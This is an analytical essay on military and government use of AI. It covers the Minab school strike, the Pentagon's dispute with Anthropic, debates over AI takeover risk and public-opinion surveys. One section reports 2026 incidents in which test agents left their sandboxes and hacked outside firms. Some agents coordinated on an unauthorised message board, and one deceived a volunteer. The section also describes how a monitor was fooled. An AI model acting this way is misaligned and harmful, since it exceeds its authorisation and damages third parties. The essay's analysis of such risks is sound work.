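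On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and some other totals exceed 170.

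According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon finished most of its investigation months ago but had not published it by mid-October, and advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were then planning to hold it back until after the November elections. The details therefore come mainly from officials who worked on the investigation and spoke to reporters anonymously.

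By their account, the first mistake was years old and did not involve AI. Military intelligence had listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the school stood on land that had been part of the compound. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

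The site was still labelled as a military facility when staff entered it into Maven, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a target list used to take hours, but Maven cut much of the work to a few minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators didn't know why those staff expected this.

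Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that this function had already caught some anomalies. The software might therefore have caught the Minab error if it had been designed to look for such errors, but people at Central Command were relying on a check that didn't exist.

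Political leaders and commanders made other choices that made the mistake harder to catch. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had made cuts of about 90% to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. Senior officials also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

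United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The people who attack a target are legally responsible for checking it, whatever software they use.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the deaths to human error and called the early speculation about AI wrong. The later findings support much of this. Maven did not create the false record or launch the missiles, and armed forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a strike the US government blamed on outdated maps.

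But "humans, not AI" is an incomplete explanation. Maven helped Central Command prepare targets so quickly that little time was left for checking, and some staff trusted it to notice problems. As in the benefit scandals, a fast system processed a false record, and people removed or skipped the checks that might have caught it.

Many reports say that Claude was part of the version of Maven used in the war, but the Asser Institute notes in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that this strike did not necessarily involve Claude. Nobody knows how many deaths in the whole war involved AI. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran by American and Israeli air strikes up to 7 April. AI may have helped select many of the targets, but it would be wrong to attribute all of these deaths to it.

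### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon had accepted both limits at first. It began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. When the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

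Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly practical. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. The government can lawfully buy a lot of data about people's movements and habits, but until recently it would have needed a huge number of analysts to combine these records into a profile of everyone. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray the purpose its founders created it for.

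The Pentagon's main argument was about who had authority over military operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but he would not let a supplier veto operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned for permission. An officer would have good reason not to want to do that in the middle of a war. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during an operation.

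The dispute is mainly over who should set the limits. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so the Pentagon can argue that its position is more democratic. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's own directive permits them and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Hegseth objected to control by a company, while Anthropic objected to relying on a system that makes mistakes and to giving the state too much power over its citizens, so neither side's objection was about machines seizing power.

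At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, meaning that its products endangered military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump issued his order the next day, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic.

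In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with different results.

- **California, 27 August.** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. It was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The judge also noted that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract the day after the designation, and that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.
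- **Washington, 25 September.** The federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, while the one in the California case requires an "adversary", as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority reasoned that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

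The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other AI developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic similarly argued that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreigners to nearly every government contractor when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

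At the same hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI is unpredictable. Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon reject a supplier it didn't trust. Amodei had made a similar point about unpredictability when he argued that nobody should let Claude decide whom to kill.

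On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint was much broader than the dispute in the California court's record, where only the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained at issue. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

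## Does the record so far show that the fear is exaggerated?

The record so far doesn't show that the fear of AI takeover is exaggerated, because the record is short and comes mostly from systems too weak to take over anything. It doesn't show that the fear is justified either. People who think the fear is misplaced have better arguments than the record, based on how societies adopt and limit technology. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and both sides can find some support in those break-ins.

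### The argument from a quiet past

The simple version of the argument is that people who fear an AI takeover must be exaggerating, because no AI system has ever taken control of a society and governments use AI mostly for ordinary work.

To see how much the first part can support, suppose that the chance of a takeover is the same every year, and that one year's result doesn't affect the next. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through n years without a takeover is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would make the actual record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest value that survives:

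p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a takeover | Highest yearly chance not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and about 70 since AI research got its name. Four years without a takeover are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, even a 50% yearly chance of one, which hardly anyone believes in. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take about three centuries without a takeover.

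The 53% is the highest risk consistent with the record, and a risk of zero fits the record even better, so the high bounds are not evidence of high risk. The formula also gives 53% for pigeons, which haven't seized power in the past four years either. People dismiss that risk because they know what pigeons are like, and the four years without a takeover add almost nothing to that knowledge.

Suppose somebody in 2022 had put the chance of takeover at 10% within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, so they would have been 96% sure of no takeover in the first four years. Somebody who thought takeover impossible would have been 100% sure. These predictions are so close that four years without a takeover give almost no reason to prefer one view to the other.

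The assumptions behind the formula make the record look more informative than it is. Unlike the chatbots of 2022, the agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks by themselves. Ten years of safe crossings by cyclists are poor evidence that a bridge can carry lorries. Someone who thinks only 2026 resembles the dangerous period has one year of data and an upper bound of 95%. A takeover that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone who examines the record will find no such takeover.

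The ordinariness of government AI adds little, because the fear is mostly about systems far more capable than the ones that sort letters.

### Failed predictions of doom

James Lewis's essay for CSIS draws on a longer record of predictions, including those about famine, overpopulation, peak oil and the energy crisis, and a pundit's 2019 claim that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million deaths over three years. If predictions of catastrophe nearly always fail, a new one deserves suspicion, especially when companies and commentators can attract attention by making it.

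But Lewis lists only failures, so nobody can calculate from his list how often such warnings fail. Some predicted disasters also shrank because people responded. After scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments phased them out, and new varieties of wheat and rice fed many of the people whom writers in the 1960s expected to starve. The pandemic prediction was closer to the truth than Lewis suggests. His figure of 7 million deaths matches the confirmed count, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

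*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress in AI, draws the opposite lesson from Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers", who turned out to be right, saw how fast it was spreading and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" reasoned that the world rarely changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why.

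One success doesn't show that growthers are usually right. The forecasters acknowledge that a critic could point to false alarms, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. They reply that people should weigh the evidence for each danger, and that being very unsure whether something is safe doesn't justify acting as if it were.

Lewis considers global nuclear war a real existential threat even though it has never happened, because he can describe how it would happen, with thousands of warheads on missiles that arrive in less than 40 minutes. So he doesn't treat the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety. He believes that nuclear weapons have a credible way to destroy civilisation and that AI doesn't, but his essay offers little argument for the claim about AI.

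### Can society keep AI within limits?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has studied information technology policy for four decades. He thinks that computer scientists are too impressed by AI's success to judge its place in society. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, he concludes in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that society shapes how far AI can go.

The University Network's *Georgia Tech Scholar* sets out Mueller's reasons. AI systems get their goals from people rather than developing them spontaneously. When a system seems to misbehave, the cause is usually a flaw in the goal. In Mueller's example, an AI controlling a boat in a racing game scored more points by circling part of the course than by racing. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and Mueller says that in such cases "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem".

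Mueller also argues that software can't take over the physical world by itself, because it would need robots, factories, energy and communications, and some way to maintain them all. AI also has many different uses, which come under different rules. Drug regulators and doctors oversee medical AI, while copyright law covers the text that companies use to train their models. Mueller would rather strengthen the rules for each sector than write one set for all AI.

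People who fear a takeover also cite examples like the boat. Many of them expect a far more capable system to pursue a badly chosen goal as single-mindedly as the boat did, rather than to rebel, and they doubt anyone could stop it. Reprogramming works only if people notice the fault in time and the system can't prevent the repair. Both conditions held for the boat, but neither is certain for a system that can write software and detect when people are testing it.

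The point about factories and energy is a strong objection to a sudden takeover by today's software. It is weaker against a gradual one, in which people build the robots and give AI control of the power stations because it saves money. Mueller is surely right that society shapes technology, but societies can shape it badly, as they did in the nuclear arms race. His argument shows that a takeover is not inevitable, and most people who campaign against one would agree, since they are trying to prevent it.

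In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the focus on rogue machines misleads many people, who find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential danger. He thinks the main danger is the power that such AI would give its users, who could then easily create dangerous technologies. This could justify a fear of extinction even if Mueller is right about machines, but it gives less support to a fear of takeover, because the people who used the AI would be in control.

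Mueller also points out that experts disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be. The term usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at almost any task. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the same university, puts the chance that anyone will build AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. In his view, AI can make predictions but has no stake in anything, so people still have to supply the goals and values that guide a decision. He adds that AI companies benefit from exaggeration because it attracts investment and can lead to safety rules that burden their smaller rivals.

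A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but doesn't refute it. Lindsay also defines AGI very strictly, as a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. An AI system might not need to be better than people at everything to take control, and people could hand control to one whose only advantage was its lower cost.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed argument that people will stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after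 the first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but hospitals that adopted it found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

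Slow adoption would also protect people from misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model.

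AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients. In a study the group cites, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and all three have strong reasons to hurry. The 76% figure shows fast adoption but not a loss of control, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion is very different from letting it decide.

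Governments provide better evidence that organisations sometimes trust a system before testing it. Michigan let crude software issue fraud accusations before anyone had shown that it could detect fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that officials eventually stopped it. That defence works when there is time to correct the harm, but a takeover might not leave enough time.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help find out. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose probability reflects how unpredictable the future is. They also reject attempts to quantify AI risk, because there are no comparable cases and no precise model for an AI catastrophe. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and a poker player can calculate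 the odds from the rules.

The AI Futures Project objects that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly more reliable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one has a reliable estimate of the danger, officials can't cite them to show that the public is exaggerating, because calling a fear exaggerated requires some idea of how large the danger is. They describe what they consider the median outcome, and don't claim to know what comes after it or try to prove that a takeover is impossible.

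The two sides disagree most about whether AI will soon start improving itself. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that this would begin within two to ten years and lead to systems far beyond human ability. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed much less capable than that. If AI improves itself that far, the history of electricity will be a poor guide.

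### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Developers run such tests in an isolated environment, but the models got out onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. It concludes that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

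OpenAI also let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days to examine how the models had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were trying to get past a hacking test. About 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

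OpenAI had a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity on 27 June. It adds that they traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. In the end, Hugging Face detected and contained the intruders, largely with its own AI-based defences.

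Other companies then reported similar cases:

- **Anthropic.** On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. It later found a fourth case, from January. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.
- **Meta.** One of its models hacked another company during a security test after an error by a testing partner, according to Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*.
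- **Google.** The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic at first treated its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real and interpreted that evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also calls the models reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task.

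The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable. A different model originally stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

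These incidents were losses of control in the loose sense that the models did things nobody had authorised, to companies that had no part in the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the OpenAI and Anthropic cases at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It gives the same rating to an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that incident, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer recognised the deception and refused.

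None of these incidents came close to a takeover. The think tank found that the agents were fixated on completing their tasks and had no broader goal. Anthropic found no sign that its models had worked with other agents, pursued aims of their own or tried to hide what they did. People had told the models to hack something, had switched off some of their usual safeguards and were not watching them in real time. The incidents all happened in tests, and none involved AI that a government was using for public services or war. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

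The agents were just trying to finish their tasks, but that is only partly reassuring. In many takeover scenarios the AI also has no goal beyond finishing a task, and the danger comes from what it does along the way. Mythos 5 looked for money and opened accounts because it needed them for the exercise. Those scenarios describe similar behaviour on a much larger scale, with an AI system gathering resources because they help with almost any goal. A takeover would also require the system to defeat people trying to stop it, and these agents failed against a company's defences and an alert volunteer.

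The incidents also test the sceptics' arguments, with mixed results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect several layers of protection to catch a misbehaving system. At OpenAI, one layer triggered an alarm and people overruled it, but another company's defences then worked. They also expect AI to help defenders, as it did at Hugging Face.

Mueller expects developers to repair faults, and Anthropic has made some progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, and its tests before release hadn't revealed the problem. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was a simulation.

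The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are inevitable in complicated systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. The term makes the attack sound less sinister, but it isn't necessarily reassuring, because Perrow thought that some technologies with such accidents, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep.

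The way these cases came to light also weakens the argument that a lack of known incidents shows the fear is exaggerated. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August, after it had started looking. It eventually searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious, which is good evidence that such events were rare at Anthropic. But the public record contained no such events until the summer of 2026, and people could have taken their absence as a sign that they didn't happen.

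### What forecasters expect

Asking experts for a probability is another way to judge the danger. Hilliard and colleagues argue that the threat of takeover is low, citing estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 3% from AI experts. Both figures are medians from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which excludes a takeover that leaves people alive. The same forecasters gave higher figures, about 2% and 12%, for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

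Forecasters in that tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. The typical superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The 0.38% estimate for extinction could still be right, but the people who gave it expected AI to improve much more slowly than it has.

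| Who | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
| Sceptics in a Forecasting Research Institute study | 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
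| Worried experts in the same study | 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | 2026 | AI causes extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Dozens of current and former officials, in DiMolfetta | 2026 | Humans lose control of AI | 10% or more |

The newest estimates are among the highest, but this doesn't show that expert opinion has shifted. Hubinger is one person, and the officials included are only those who gave at least 10%, so their answers aren't an average for all officials. The estimates also cover different outcomes and time periods. Yudkowsky's estimate would fall above the range in the table, and Lindsay's would fall below it.

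A low probability of extinction also isn't a small risk. If 0.38% of an airline's flights crashed, or about one in every 260, nobody would call its passengers' fear exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this comparison, because airline crash rates come from counting crashes, while the 0.38% estimate for AI comes from personal judgement. But if that makes the estimate unreliable, low estimates aren't a reason for calm either.

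The 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* examined why forecasters differ so much. It brought together 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, who read each other's arguments and discussed them at length. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

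The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including a large fall in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause one of these outcomes at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do such damage and whether the damage would amount to an existential catastrophe.

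## Does hearing about administrative and defensive uses reduce the fear?

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people fear an AI takeover less after hearing how governments use AI. The nearest evidence only partly supports the proposal. In a British experiment, people who read about the benefits of AI in public services trusted the government more, but they also felt more strongly that control over important decisions was slipping away. For military AI, the only evidence is surveys of which uses people support, and many supporters are also worried about AI.

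### Reading about AI in public services

The British study, published by political scientists in 2025, was a survey experiment in which randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answered the same questions. The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel. Each person read, in random order, three short descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. After each description, they answered questions about trust, control and AI.

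Every description came in five versions. In the human version of the tax example, officials check each return by hand, which is tedious, so they sometimes make mistakes and refunds arrive late. In the benefits version, an AI system checks each return in seconds, finds misplaced decimal points, speeds up refunds and saves money. That description is very close to what officials would say if they followed the proposal.

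The other three versions repeated the benefits and then added one problem:

- **Dependency.** The tax office has laid off many of its auditors. When the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody left has the expertise to find the cause.
- **Contestability.** Officials sign the AI's decisions without checking them. If a taxpayer objects, the AI also handles the first review, and only a lawsuit guarantees that a human will look at the case.
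- **Assessability.** The manufacturer keeps the system's rules secret. The AI gives no reasons for its decisions, and nobody can check the suspicion that it favours the wealthy.

The researchers measured trust with two statements, including "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions". They measured the sense of lost control with one statement that the country is losing control over important government decisions and another that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life. People answered on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below combine all three services.

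| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits version raised trust by half a point, a moderate effect for a text that takes a minute to read, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Adding any one of the problems more than cancelled the gain in trust and, compared with the human version, raised the sense of lost control by well over a point.

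The benefits version had slightly different effects in the three services. Trust rose most for welfare (0.67 points), where the sense of lost control rose least (0.23 points, which could be due to chance). For bail, where the AI scores the risk of releasing a defendant, trust rose by 0.38 points and the sense of lost control by 0.43. People may object less to AI that speeds up welfare payments than to AI that helps decide who goes to jail, but the differences between services are too small to be sure.

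An earlier, smaller test with 301 other people suggests why even good news can make people feel less in control. Those who read only about the benefits agreed 0.81 points more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. They also felt it was somewhat harder to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions. The text had mentioned neither problem, so people seem to have inferred that an office where AI checks everything depends on AI.

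The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Among people who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read about the benefits. This difference is probably partly because the AI in the benefits text was already doing the work. When the text included a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

The researchers also give 45.4% as the share of the human group who felt a lack of control. One of the two figures might be a copying error, but their tables are consistent with both. The separate results for tax, welfare and bail imply that roughly 44% of this group wanted more AI. The group's average score for lost control was 4.14, just above the midpoint of the scale, so slightly under half of the group could well have scored above the midpoint.

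The tax office in the human version was slow and made mistakes, while the AI office in the benefits version was fast and accurate. People may therefore have trusted the government more because the office worked better, regardless of whether it used AI. But a faster, more accurate office should, if anything, make people feel that things are under control, so the AI itself probably caused the increased sense of lost control.

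The results for the three problems are harder to interpret. The texts about them presented failures as established facts and used strong language, such as "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No group read about human officials who ignore appeals or refuse to give reasons, which might have upset people just as much. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to bad government. The problems are realistic, though. Dutch parents could not find out why the tax authority suspected them, and many people accused by Robodebt and MiDAS had no practical way to correct the mistake.

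The sense of lost control is this experiment's closest measure of fear of takeover, because it resembles the worry behind a gradual takeover. But neither statement mentions AI, and someone who agrees that anonymous forces run their life may be thinking of bankers or civil servants. The participants also answered within minutes of reading about an imaginary system, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

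### Failure by success

The researchers call the pattern they expect "failure by success". They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what can go wrong when one party, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act for it. A homeowner who hires a builder needs to be able to inspect the work, replace the builder and dispute the bill. Similarly, citizens and officials who hand work to AI need to be able to understand its decisions, take the work back and challenge mistakes. In each of the experiment's three problems, one of these conditions is not met.

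In this theory, AI first makes services faster and cheaper, and people trust the government more. This encourages the government to use AI more widely and dismiss its own experts. As AI spreads, more people learn that they can't understand, reverse or challenge its decisions, and trust falls below where it started.

The experiment supports part of this story by showing that people like the benefits but are swayed more by learning about a problem. However, it compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people as AI spread, so it can't show that the whole sequence will happen. People might get used to government AI, as many did to online banking, or governments might keep enough experts and set up proper appeals.

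If the theory is even roughly right, a campaign about the benefits would be fragile, because people who later learned of a problem would trust the government less than they had before the campaign. In the experiment, participants who read about both the benefits and a problem trusted the government about half a point less than those who read about slow human officials. A real campaign would also face journalists and opposition politicians who look for such problems.

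### What Americans expect from AI in government

Officials who talk about AI in public services would face an already somewhat doubtful audience. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 Americans how AI would affect the effectiveness of government services over the next ten years. 24% expected a positive effect, 31% expected a negative one, 28% thought good and bad would balance, and 17% were not sure.

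This is a fairly good result by the standards of the survey. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in its two rounds, only medical research had a better balance of answers, at 57% positive and 16% negative. Personal privacy and data security had the worst, at 6% positive and 69% negative. That is awkward for officials because faster tax and benefit decisions usually depend on combining people's personal data.

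Heavy users of AI were more positive than negative about AI in government services (36% to 24%), while people who had not used AI in the past month were more negative than positive (40% to 12%). Another 31% of the non-users were unsure, so some of them may be open to persuasion. Republicans were slightly more positive than negative (31% to 26%), while Democrats were twice as likely to be negative as positive (37% to 18%). Because a Republican is in the White House, some of these answers may reflect feelings about the government rather than about AI.

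Annenberg asked whether services would work better, which is a separate question from whether people fear a takeover. A person can expect AI to process passports quickly and still fear what it might become, or expect it to process them badly and therefore think it could never take over.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

The best evidence on military uses comes from the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries. They asked how appropriate each of six uses was, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The first three uses don't involve lethal force, and the last three do:

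1. Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
2. Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
3. Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
4. Identifying possible targets for future air strikes
5. Suggesting ways to attack during combat
6. Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Destroying units alone |
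|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
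| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

People were more accepting than the debate about killer robots might suggest. Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, except the British one for destroying enemy units without human intervention. That use had the least support in every country, although it was described in the question as a "defence system". The survey had no version without that phrase, so we can't tell whether the word "defence" increased support, but it clearly didn't raise support to the level of the other uses.

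The averages leave out people who gave no opinion, and some countries had many of them. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who answered none of the six questions tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines that kill by themselves. The true level of support may therefore be somewhat lower. The survey also closed on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so it is a poor guide to opinion since then.

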